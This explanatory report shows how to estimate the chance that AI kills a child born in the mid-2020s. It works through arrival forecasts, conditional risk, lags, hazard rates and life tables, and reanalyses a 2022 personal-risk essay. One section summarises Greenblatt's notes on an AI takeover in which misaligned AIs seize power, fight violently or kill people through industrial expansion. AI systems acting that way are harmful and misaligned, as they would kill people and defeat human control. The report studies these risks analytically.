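# The Probability of an AI Catastrophe Within the Lifetime of a Child Born in the Mid-2020s

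## The question and the quantities it needs

The probability of an AI catastrophe within a child's lifetime is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or a disaster approaching it, while a person born today is still alive. A child born in 2025 turns 75 in 2100, so the period runs roughly to the end of the century. Estimates usually combine two forecasts. One gives dates for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The other gives the probability that its arrival leads to catastrophe.

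### The debate of September 2026

People have argued about the dangers of superhuman AI since the online forums of the 1990s, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* recounts. The wider public took up the argument after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at the AI company OpenAI, resigned from its competitor Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had 164.8 million views within days, according to Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This was his own estimate, not the company's, and it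 concerned systems that do not exist yet. He later added that the risk from the models then available was low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes.

Parents heard the warnings about AI as statements about their children. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder reading the warnings on her phone as she walked home from her children's elementary school, and stopping in the street. *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the report published by Vesti.bg, has more of these accounts. Kinder used to study AI policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, but says she reacted that morning as a mother. Liz Black, a writer with a son of three and a half, describes the worry as a constant low noise at the back of her mind. A therapist from North Carolina took a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter to Congress and asked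 her representatives' staff what they were doing about the threat.

Polls from the same weeks suggest that many Americans shared such parents' worry. Politico surveyed 2,064 US adults between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of this worry predates Coxon's post. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, though only 6% named AI among their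 top two issues.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities of catastrophe. If 63% of adults see at least a moderate risk, the actual risk could still be 1% or 50%. The percentages also aren't tied to a date by which a catastrophe would happen. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, which is that AI could destroy humanity "one day".

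Hubinger's figure does not answer the parents' question, first because its window, the period over which the risk is added up, is too short. It ends in September 2036, when a child born in 2025 will be 10 or 11. The same child turns 18 in 2043, and most of an ordinary life comes after that. Accounts of even the short window differ. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years, while a summary above the Los Angeles Times article applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", which ends when the child is four or five.

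Anyone who puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10% must put extinction by 2100 at 10% or more, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The figure for 2100 stays at 10% if all the risk falls before 2036, but rises to about 54% if each decade carries a new 10% risk (own arithmetic). Hubinger's post is consistent with either assumption.

The second difficulty is that the chance of extinction differs from the chance that one child dies. Extinction would kill any child alive at the time, but AI might also help cause a pandemic that killed one person in three. A forecast of extinction leaves that case out. Many people seem to have cases of this sort in mind. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

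### What kind of number this is

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given their evidence. An insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at one in 300 by counting fires in many houses, but nobody has a similar count for civilisations that built transformative AI. One way to interpret a probability of 10% is that the person finds the event exactly as believable as drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten.

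Two informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making an arithmetic error, and estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gives 10% to 20% but calls all such numbers a gut feeling, and Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no field has a record of predicting an event of this kind. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside an AI company may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders are more likely to interpret it as they would an engineer's failure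 rate for an aircraft.

Subjective probabilities obey rules that make calculation possible. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, and the probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. It also matters to read a low number as low. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* describes the view that AI will lead to human extinction as a fringe opinion among industry experts. That can be true while many of them share Hubinger's estimate, because someone who puts the risk at a little over 10% still thinks humanity is much more likely than not to get through the decade.

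### When it arrives, and what follows if it does

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so a forecast is best given as a probability for each year, plus the probability that it does not arrive by 2100. Together these probabilities are called the arrival distribution. Adding up the yearly probabilities gives the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by the end of each year. The following table gives an invented example.

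| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 45% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 65% |
| 2061–2100 | 15% | 80% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | |

The running total in the right-hand column can never fall, and it need not reach 100%. If the chance for 2041–2060 is spread evenly over those years, the total passes one half in 2045, and a forecaster with these beliefs would probably name that year if asked for a single date. That date leaves out the forecaster's one-in-five chance of arrival before a child born in 2025 turns six, and the one-in-five chance that the child reaches 75 without seeing it.

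The second forecast is the probability of catastrophe conditional on arrival, which counts only the futures in which transformative AI arrives. The word "if" usually marks a conditional statement. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens "most people could die". Someone could agree with the first statement, which Axios quotes, and still think that nobody will build superintelligence this century, so it can't be used alone to estimate the danger to anyone.

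With an arrival probability and a conditional risk in hand, the simplest calculation is one multiplication. Suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100 is 80%, as in the table, and the chance of catastrophe conditional on arrival is 10%. Picture 100 equally likely futures. Transformative AI arrives in 80 of them, and a tenth of those 80, which is 8, end in catastrophe. The answer is 8%:

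0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

Mistaking the conditional 10% for the overall risk would cause only a small error here. If the arrival probability were 20%, the overall risk would be 2%, and the same mistake would overstate it fivefold.

The mistake is easy to make because people often quote the two numbers together without explaining how they relate. In *Mourning a life without AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about giving up the hope of raising a family, Jurkovic thinks it more likely than not that AI will have killed everyone within 20 years. In the discussion below the essay, he puts superintelligence "within our lifetimes" at about 85% and his "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at about two thirds. If the two thirds is conditional on superintelligence, the overall risk is about 57%. If it is already the overall risk, the conditional risk must be about 78% (own arithmetic).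 It is unclear from the discussion which he meant.

A reader named Nina answered that Jurkovic could very probably raise a family fairly normally. She roughly estimated a 1% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5% chance that it would kill everyone within 100 years of being built. Multiplied together, these give 0.05%, less than a thousandth of Jurkovic's estimate. Splitting the risk into two probabilities shows that they disagree on both. It also shows that the comparison is unfair, since Nina's figure for the arrival of superintelligence covers only 20 years and Jurkovic's covers a lifetime. Nina's figures cannot be used to estimate the risk to a child who may live to 2100, because she does not say how likely superintelligence is after the first 20 years.

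### What the multiplication leaves open

The toy answer of 8% is a probability of "catastrophe", so its meaning depends on how that word is defined. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describing the event as "literally everyone on the planet dying". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes that most people would survive. If half of humanity survived the catastrophe, an 8% chance of it would mean about a 4% chance of death for a child with average odds of survival.

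The answer also depends on the lag, which is the time between the arrival of transformative AI and the catastrophe. Nina's 5% included lags of up to a century. If transformative AI arrived in 2090 and disaster followed 30 years later, a person born in 2025 would be 95 if still alive, but would more likely have already died of something else. The toy case counts that disaster in full because it treats arrival and catastrophe as simultaneous.

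A catastrophe falls within the child's lifetime only if the child is still alive when it happens. Some people born in 2025 will die of illness or accidents first, and the later the catastrophe, the fewer of them will be left. If 70 in every 100 were still alive when a catastrophe killed everyone, it would be the cause of death for 70 of the 100. Ordinary risks also matter when the estimated chance of death is very low. Nina had put the chance of Jurkovic's family dying within 20 years at far below 1%, and another reader pointed out that everyday causes of death alone probably make it higher than that.

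The toy case also applies the same 10% risk to every year of arrival. Suppose instead that arrival by 2030 carries a 25% risk, because nobody has had time to prepare, and that any later arrival carries 5%. With the chances in the table, the total is still 8% (20% × 25% + 60% × 5%; own arithmetic). But more than half of the risk now comes from arrivals before the child is six, compared with a quarter under the constant 10%. The total would also rise more on news that AI was coming sooner than expected. Whether early arrival really is more dangerous, and by how much, has to be judged from evidence about AI.

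Forecasters disagree about the 80% figure, partly because they have different milestones in mind and partly because few of them say much about the last decades of the century. Those decades matter much more to a parent asking about a child's whole lifetime than to one asking about the next 18 years.

The last open question is what the forecaster assumes other people will do. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times explainer argue that most predicted disasters, from the population explosion to the Y2K computer bug, failed to happen because people saw them coming and fixed the problem. Some people want to act on AI now. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and 31% opposed one, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. A conditional risk of 10% might be the risk if AI companies keep racing, or it might be an average of, say, 15% if they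 race and 5% if governments step in, with each equally likely. A parent who learns only the 10% cannot tell which the forecaster meant, or how much of the risk depends on what governments do.

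## The basic calculation

A little notation turns the multiplication behind the toy answer of 8% into a formula. Write F(t) for the probability that transformative AI has arrived by the end of year t, and q for the conditional risk. Write R(t) for the cumulative risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by the end of year t. The calculation is then:

R(2100) = F(2100) × q

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, divides the danger from superintelligence this century in the same way. An overall risk is also easy to mistake for q. McAleese lists two surveys of experts, one with an 18% chance that human-level machine intelligence causes an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) and one with a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. McAleese also lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of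 10%, but this is the probability of a catastrophe from AI during the 21st century, so it already includes the chance that the AI never arrives. Multiplying it by an arrival probability of 80% would count that chance twice.

### Adding up the arrival years

To allow for a lag, and for a conditional risk that changes with the arrival date, take the arrival years one at a time. Let p(a) be the probability that transformative AI arrives in year a, which is F(a) − F(a − 1), and let q(a) be the conditional risk for an arrival in that year. Let G(k) be the probability that the lag is no longer than k years, given that the arrival does lead to a catastrophe. The cumulative risk by year T is:

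R(T) = the sum, over every arrival year a up to T, of p(a) × q(a) × G(T − a)

The invented forecast in the previous section had a 25% chance of transformative AI arriving between 2031 and 2040, or 2.5% a year if each year is equally likely. If the conditional risk is 10% and nine in ten catastrophes come within 65 years of arrival, the year 2035 contributes 0.025 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.00225, or about 0.2%. The full sum has 75 such terms, one for each year from 2026 to 2100. We can add them because transformative AI can arrive for the first time in only one year, so the sum counts no future twice.

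If we assume every lag is very short, G equals 1 and drops out. This assumption overstates the risk because it counts disasters that would happen after 2100. If q(a) is also the same in every year, it moves outside the sum. The yearly arrival probabilities then add up to F(T), which leaves F(T) × q.

A single value of q gives the same answer for 2100 as q(a) if it is the average of q(a), weighted by the probability of each arrival year. But it can give badly wrong answers for earlier dates. In the example above, where arrival by 2030 was more dangerous, a constant 10% gives a risk by 2030 of 20% × 10% = 2%, instead of the correct 20% × 25% = 5%.

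Even the full sum has no term for a disaster that weaker AI causes before transformative AI arrives, such as a pandemic that terrorists engineer with a chatbot's help. It also assumes that F accounts for everything that might prevent arrival, such as a nuclear war or a ban. Some forecasters assume that nothing will disrupt progress, so using their dates unchanged makes F too high.

### The effect of a lag

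A fixed lag is the easiest case. If every catastrophe came exactly ten years after arrival, only arrivals by the end of 2090 could cause one by the end of 2100, so the cumulative risk would be q × F(2090). The invented forecast had a 15% chance of arrival between 2061 and 2100. Suppose 9 of those percentage points fall before the end of 2090 and 6 in the last decade. Then F(2090) is 74% and F(2100) is 80%. With a conditional risk of 10%, the lag lowers the cumulative risk from 8% to 7.4%.

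The same lag matters much more over a shorter period, such as the years until the child turns 18 in 2043. In the invented forecast, F(2043) is 48% and F(2033) is 27.5%, so a ten-year lag cuts the risk by the end of 2043 from 4.8% to about 2.8% (own arithmetic). The effect depends on how much of the arrival probability lies in the last ten years of the period, and this forecaster thinks transformative AI is more likely to arrive in the ten years before 2043 than in the 2090s.

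Real lags would vary. If half of all catastrophes came immediately on arrival and the other half 30 years later, the cumulative risk by 2100 would be the average of q × F(2100) and q × F(2070). With F(2070) at 68%, that is again 7.4%. Uncertainty about the lag therefore has little effect on a lifetime estimate, unless lags of many decades are likely or most of the arrival probability falls late in the century.

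Part of the lag can come from the choice of milestone. A forecaster may give dates for AI that matches people at most jobs, while the conditional risk concerns superintelligence. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median estimates were a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would do so within 30. These forecasts are old, but anyone who combines figures for the two milestones has to allow for the time between them.

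The definition of q may also include a time limit. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe "within ten years of arrival", the 10% already excludes later catastrophes. G should then describe only the timing of catastrophes within those ten years.

### Transition risk and state risk

The formulas so far assume that the arrival of transformative AI either sets off a catastrophe or does not. This is called a transition risk, or step risk. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in some condition. The distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The entry uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody deflects them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The length of a transition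 does not generally determine its total risk.

For a transition risk with a constant q and no lag, the formula is the one above:

R(T) = q × F(T)

For a state risk, let h be the hazard, which is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is what remains:

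R = 1 − (1 − h)^n

A hazard of 1% a year over 75 years gives a 53% chance of catastrophe. Adding the yearly risks would give 75%, which is too high because a catastrophe can happen in the fortieth year only if none happened in the first 39. For very small hazards the two methods nearly agree, and 0.01% a year gives about 0.75% with either.

The hazard may also change over time. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write the probability of surviving to a given date as e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up continuously from now until then. They call X cumulative risk when it covers the whole future, but X is not a probability. It can be greater than 1, and an X of 0.10 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe.

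In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of transition risk, the hazard depends on how fast technology is advancing and falls to zero if progress stops. One of their examples is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. In the simplest version, doubling the speed of progress doubles the hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk does not change. State risks remain even if progress stops. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they point out that stopping progress would not make a world that already has risky technology perfectly safe, and that new technology could also bring protection. A low F(2100) would therefore make a child safer from transformative AI, but not from engineered viruses or nuclear weapons.

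McAleese classes superintelligence as a transition risk because its arrival would settle the matter. Either the catastrophe happens soon afterwards, or people have built a superintelligence that does what they intend and can prevent later catastrophes. The argument is weaker if many companies and governments run powerful systems for decades and nobody's system can protect against all the others. Each new system might then bring a small risk of its own, and so might each year in which people could misuse the existing ones. In that case the arrival of transformative AI would be the start of a state risk:

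R(T) = the sum, over every arrival year a up to T, of p(a) × [1 − (1 − h)^(T − a)]

If transformative AI brought a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year after it arrived, the risk by the end of 2100 would be 12.2% for arrival at the end of 2035 and 2% for arrival at the end of 2090 (own arithmetic). Earlier arrival is worse for the child in this case because more of the child's life comes after it, even though each year after arrival is equally dangerous. This case is the general formula with q(a) equal to 1 and an average lag of about 500 years. The two kinds of risk can also occur together, with a large danger at arrival and a smaller one in every later year.

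### Turning a forecast into a yearly rate

Forecasters usually give the probability that something happens by a certain date, while many models need a yearly rate. The constant-hazard formula can be turned round to supply one. If P is the probability over n years, then:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses this conversion to weigh the benefits of faster scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. Its forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 170 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and subject experts debated long-run risks and revised their answers. One question was about a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050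 and 10.25% by 2100.

Clancy calculates a separate annual hazard for each period instead of spreading the 10.25% over all the years. For 2030 to 2050, he divides the chance of avoiding such a pandemic until 2050 (0.92) by the chance of avoiding one until 2030 (0.9878), which gives about 0.931. The twentieth root of that is the chance of avoiding one in a single year, and subtracting it from 1 gives the annual hazard. The experts' forecasts imply a hazard of 0.18% a year up to 2030, 0.35% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05% a year after that. Clancy regards these changes in the hazard as weak evidence, partly because only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

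A single rate fitted to the 10.25% would be 0.14% a year, which implies a 3.7% chance of such a pandemic by 2050, less than half of the 8% that the experts gave (own arithmetic). Noticing a mistake like this requires forecasts for several dates, and many forecasts of AI risk cover only one.

For AI, Clancy does use a single rate, the yearly chance that extinction or transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. Clancy takes a year of world economic growth above 15% as the sign of transformative AI. The experts' forecasts add up to a 30.1% chance of one or the other by 2100, and the superforecasters' to 3.65%. Over 77 years, these come to about 0.46% and 0.05% a year. Clancy admits that a constant rate probably doesn't match what the forecasters believed, but considers it good enough for adjusting the pandemic forecasts.

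A constant annual rate is not good enough for estimating the risk to a child. The following table applies one to the invented forecast, assuming a conditional risk of 10% and no lag. A constant rate of 0.11% a year gives a total risk of 8% over the 75 years from 2026 to 2100 (own arithmetic).

| By the end of | Age of a child born in 2025 | Risk from the arrival forecast | Risk at a constant yearly rate |
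|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 2043 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 2060 | 35 | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 2100 | 75 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The two methods give the same result only in the last row. With the constant rate, more than half of the risk comes after the child turns 35, whereas with the arrival forecast, more than half comes before the child turns 18.

The yearly rate is also misleading about how new information should change the estimate. In this example, the risk is zero until transformative AI arrives, 10% when it does, and zero afterwards, so no single future has a risk of 0.11% a year. If transformative AI arrived in 2031 without causing a catastrophe, a parent could put the remaining risk at zero. Someone using only the yearly rate would still expect a risk of more than 7% between 2032 and 2100.

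### A calculation from 2022

In July 2022 a 23-year-old man in the UK used the basic formula to estimate his own chance of dying because of AI. He wrote under a pseudonym, and his essay appeared on the EA Forum and on LessWrong. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, wanted to show that the danger concerns people alive today, and that nobody has to care about distant future generations to take it seriously. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

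He took the arrival probability for each year from a spreadsheet by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had used comparisons with biological systems to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and then projected when somebody could afford it. She put the chance at about 8% by 2030 and 17% by 2036, with a median date around 2050. These dates are when the computing power becomes affordable, and the AI itself could come earlier or later.

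For the conditional risk he used 7.9% in every year, a figure from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Multiplying each year's arrival probability by 7.9% and adding up the results to 2052 gave a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI within 30 years. This means that the chance of arrival by 2052 was about 47% (own arithmetic). UK actuarial tables, which give the chance of death at each age, put his chance of dying from all other causes over the same period at 5.3%. He then divided the risk from AI by the total:

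3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

If he died within 30 years, in other words, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

A LessWrong user called nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet, which discounted deaths from other causes by the chance that he was still alive at each age but did not do the same for deaths from AI. The 3.7% therefore included some futures in which he had already died of something else. Correcting this lowers the 3.7% by at most 5.3% of its value, so the risk from AI stays above 3.5% and its share of the total stays at about 40% or more (own arithmetic).

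The inputs were out of date almost immediately. In August 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median date about ten years earlier, to 2040, and put the chance of arrival by 2050 at about 60%. Combining this 60% with Carlsmith's 7.9% gives a 4.7% risk from AI, about 47% of the total. The author thought 7.9% was too low. His own rough guess was a conditional risk of 25% and a median date of 2040. Combining that 25% with Cotra's 60% gives a 15% chance of dying because of AI, about 74% of the total (own arithmetic).

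The method can still be used with newer forecasts, but it makes simplifications, most of which the author acknowledged. It assumes that the conditional risk does not depend on the arrival date, that death rates never improve, and that there is no lag. It also treats every existential catastrophe as fatal to him, although Carlsmith's definition includes futures in which people survive but lose control.

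### Why the 41% depends on the window

The chance that AI kills him was 3.7%, which is easy to confuse with the 41%. The chance that he would still be alive after 30 years was about 91%. In the comments, some readers worried about the essay's effect on people's mental health, and the author replied that 3.7% "just isn't that high".

AI's share is large because few people die between 23 and 53. As the window lengthens, the chance of death from other causes approaches 100%, while the risk from AI can never exceed 7.9%. Suppose that over 60 years other causes have a 60% chance of killing him and AI has a 7% chance. AI's share of his risk of death would then be about 10%. Over an unlimited period, it can't exceed 7.9%, because everyone eventually dies. The author said that looking only at early death had raised his result.

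Nostalgebraist objected that for this reason the 41% should not motivate anyone. People who die young, for example, are unusually likely to have been hit by a bus and unlikely to have died of Alzheimer's disease, but that does not mean a young person should worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's. Using the 41% to make decisions would make sense only for someone who placed no value on his life after 2052.

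The author largely accepted this, but answered that an early death is a greater loss. A man who avoids dying of Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas one who avoids being hit by a bus at 23 probably has another 60 years. This is a good reason to give early deaths more weight, but it does not justify the 41% figure, which gives full weight to a death at 52 and none to a death at 54. Counting the expected years of life lost to each cause would avoid this cut-off.

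The effect is even stronger for a child. Very few children in rich countries die between the ages of 5 and 18, so even a small risk from AI would be a large share of their total risk of death in those years. The share would be large mainly because childhood has become very safe, so a parent learns more from the cumulative risk.

### Comparing a speculative number with an actuarial one

Several readers on the EA Forum objected to putting the two percentages side by side. One argued that the death rates come from counts of recent deaths, while the AI figures are predictions of something that has never happened, and that showing both on the same chart made them look equally trustworthy.

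The author replied that the actuarial figure is less reliable than it looks. It applies today's death rates to the next 30 years, which assumes that medicine will not improve and that there will be no great war or much worse pandemic. He agreed that the AI figure was less reliable still, but thought the difference was one of degree. The true risk from AI might be much higher or much lower than his estimate, and if he had known which, he would already have changed the estimate. He also pointed out that governments need to compare the danger of nuclear war with everyday dangers, even though there have been no nuclear wars between today's powers to count.

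Another reader wanted error bounds. If the risk from AI could be ten times higher or lower than 3.7%, its share of the total could be anywhere from about 6% to 87%, which the reader thought was too wide a range to support the claim in the essay's title. The author asked what the bounds would mean. Error bounds on a person's height show where the true height probably lies, but 3.7% already expressed uncertainty about a single event. He could interpret a range only as a guess at what he might believe after much more thought. A third reader added that bounds on an invented probability can look more rigorous than the probability itself. The reader who had asked for bounds replied that leaving them out creates even more false confidence.

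Both sides are partly right. Someone who is unsure about q can weight each possible value by its likelihood and use the average, which is all the calculation needs because R = F × q. But the average may differ from the middle value, so a wide range can change the estimate as well as make it less certain. If conditional risks of 0.79%, 7.9% and 79% were equally likely, the average would be about 29%, and the risk of dying because of AI by 2052 would be nearly 14% instead of 3.7% (own arithmetic).

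A range also shows how easily a conclusion could be overturned. The author noted that no single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of all deaths, so each has at most a 1.3% chance of killing him over his 30 years. With a 47% chance of arrival, AI is more likely to kill him than any one of these causes if the conditional risk is above about 2.8% (this report's calculation). That threshold is only about a third of Carlsmith's figure and well inside the critic's range.

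Nuclear war, which the actuarial tables leave out, was a stronger challenge to the essay's title. A reader put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.39% a year, and the chance that someone in Britain would die in it at 50%. If the annual risk stays constant for 30 years, this comes to about 5.7% (own arithmetic), which is more than the risk from AI and slightly more than the risk from all ordinary causes combined. The author was surprised and added a warning to the essay. He wrote that he had been thinking about which disasters could kill everyone, but that one that kills a tenth or half of humanity also greatly affects a person's own chance of dying.

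## From a catastrophe in the world to the death of one child

The chance that a catastrophe kills one particular child by 2100 is lower than the cumulative risk R(2100), because some catastrophes would leave survivors and because the child may already have died of something else.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasters use "catastrophe" for at least three events. The first is extinction, which leaves no humans alive. The second is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which could be a rapid extinction or a pandemic that most people survive. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future but people may live on.

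In a text that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Paul Christiano distinguishes dying from having a bad future. He thinks there is a good chance of a bad future in which AI systems take over but don't kill everyone. He also distinguishes dying now from dying later, since people might survive the arrival of AI and then die in another disaster caused by rapid technological change.

An invented example shows how much the choice of event matters. Suppose a forecaster pictures 1,000 equally likely futures for the rest of the century:

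| What happens | Futures out of 1,000 | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and everyone dies | 25 | 100% |
| AI takes over and most people die | 35 | 75% |
| AI takes over and nobody dies | 40 | 0% |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | 20 | 20% |
| None of these | 880 | 0% |

This forecaster would put extinction at 2.5% and permanent disempowerment at 10%. If the deaths all come quickly, the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years is 8%. These figures all describe the same beliefs, but none is the chance that a given person dies. In 1,000 futures, the 25 extinctions count in full toward that chance, the next 35 futures count as three quarters each, and the 20 pandemics count as a fifth each. The total is about 55 in 1,000, or 5.5%. Using the extinction figure as a child's risk would leave out more than half of it, and using the disempowerment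 figure would overstate it by about 80%.

### The chance of dying if it happens

The factor missing from the basic formula is the probability that a given person dies if the event happens and they are alive at the time. Call it d. Leaving other causes of death aside for now, the calculation is:

chance that the child dies in the catastrophe = R × d

For extinction, d is 1. In the example, it is about 51% for an AI takeover, 69% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and 20% for the pandemic alone. A child's d may also differ from the average person's because of age. Covid-19 killed mainly older people, while the 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults. Where the child lives may matter too, since a war might leave some countries untouched.

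In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates d for a takeover, in which misaligned AIs, which act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, seize effectively all power. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill, in expectation, about 50% of the people now living. The 50% is an average over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by how likely each one is, and the calculation requires only this average, as with the conditional risk.

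With these figures, a 10% risk of takeover becomes about a 5% risk of death for the child:

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

The risk of extinction is 2.5%, which is half of the takeover risk. In the other half, the child lives on in a world that AI controls. The 2022 calculation in the previous section effectively set d at 1. If d were 0.5, the young man's 3.7% chance of dying because of AI would fall to about 1.9% (own arithmetic).

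### How Greenblatt reaches one half

Greenblatt thinks the largest danger after a takeover would be industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants as fast as they could might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere, and people would die as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so even a very weak motive to keep them alive could be enough. He puts the chance of such a motive at about 85%, and the chance that it fails to save people anyway at about 20%, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing one another. This gives roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough.

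He then allows that AIs may care about people much more than this, or may not want to expand quickly. After adjusting for this, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects it to kill about 30% of people.

AIs might also want to kill people for its own sake. He considers this unlikely, giving it an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, the takeover itself could be violent, especially if the AIs were too weak to be sure of winning without mass killing. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the fighting to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

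Adding these up, he arrives at a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die on average:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

His two headline estimates cover different periods. He counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so a takeover in 2040 could lead to one as late as 2340. The 50% covers people alive when he wrote and has no time limit. Since his sum includes the whole 25% for extinction, it counts every extinction as killing all of these people. That is right only if the extinction comes within their lifetimes, or if AI has extended their lives until it does. The chance of dying in a takeover's aftermath by 2100 could therefore be somewhat lower than 50%.

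His definition of death is also broader than a doctor's. It includes changing someone's brain so much, without their consent, that they become an extremely different person, and copying someone's mind into a computer against their wishes. For a parent who counts only bodily death, d should be slightly lower.

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and says that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% should make little difference to what they do. It makes a large difference to the child's risk, though. With a 10% chance of takeover, the child's chance of death is 2.5% in the first case and 9% in the second. A reader commenting on the essay put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at 10% to 15% at most. If it is 15%, and such a motive still fails to protect them a fifth of the time, people survive industrial expansion in only about 12% of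 takeovers, and the child's risk is close to 9% (own arithmetic).

### How long the child would otherwise live

A life table starts with 100,000 newborns and applies a death rate at each age to find how many are alive at every birthday. A period life table for 2025 uses that year's death rates at every age, so it assumes that a child born in 2025 will face the same risk at 75 as people who were 75 in 2025. A cohort life table follows people born in one year and uses the death rates that demographers expect them to face at each age.

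Cohort life expectancy, which allows for future improvements in death rates, is several years higher than period life expectancy, which does not. The UK's Office for National Statistics gives the example of a woman aged 26 in 2026, who can expect to live another 58.0 years at that year's death rates but 62.6 years with future improvements included. The gap is wider for babies. Girls born in the UK in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2, while boys have 79.4 and 86.9. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) puts the period life expectancy of a child born in the United States in 2025 at 79.0 years and the cohort figure at 84.2. Worldwide, period life expectancy is 73.8 years, according to the UN figures in INED's *All countries*.

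Cohort figures are forecasts too. The British projection assumes that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. A girl born in 2024 could expect to live 87.1 years if they fell by only 0.5% a year, and 94.0 years if they fell by 1.9%. Demographers also revise their projections as new data come in. The Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections* lowered the life expectancy of a boy born in 2025 to 87.1 years, from 87.9 in the 2020-based version, partly because life expectancy had been rising more slowly.

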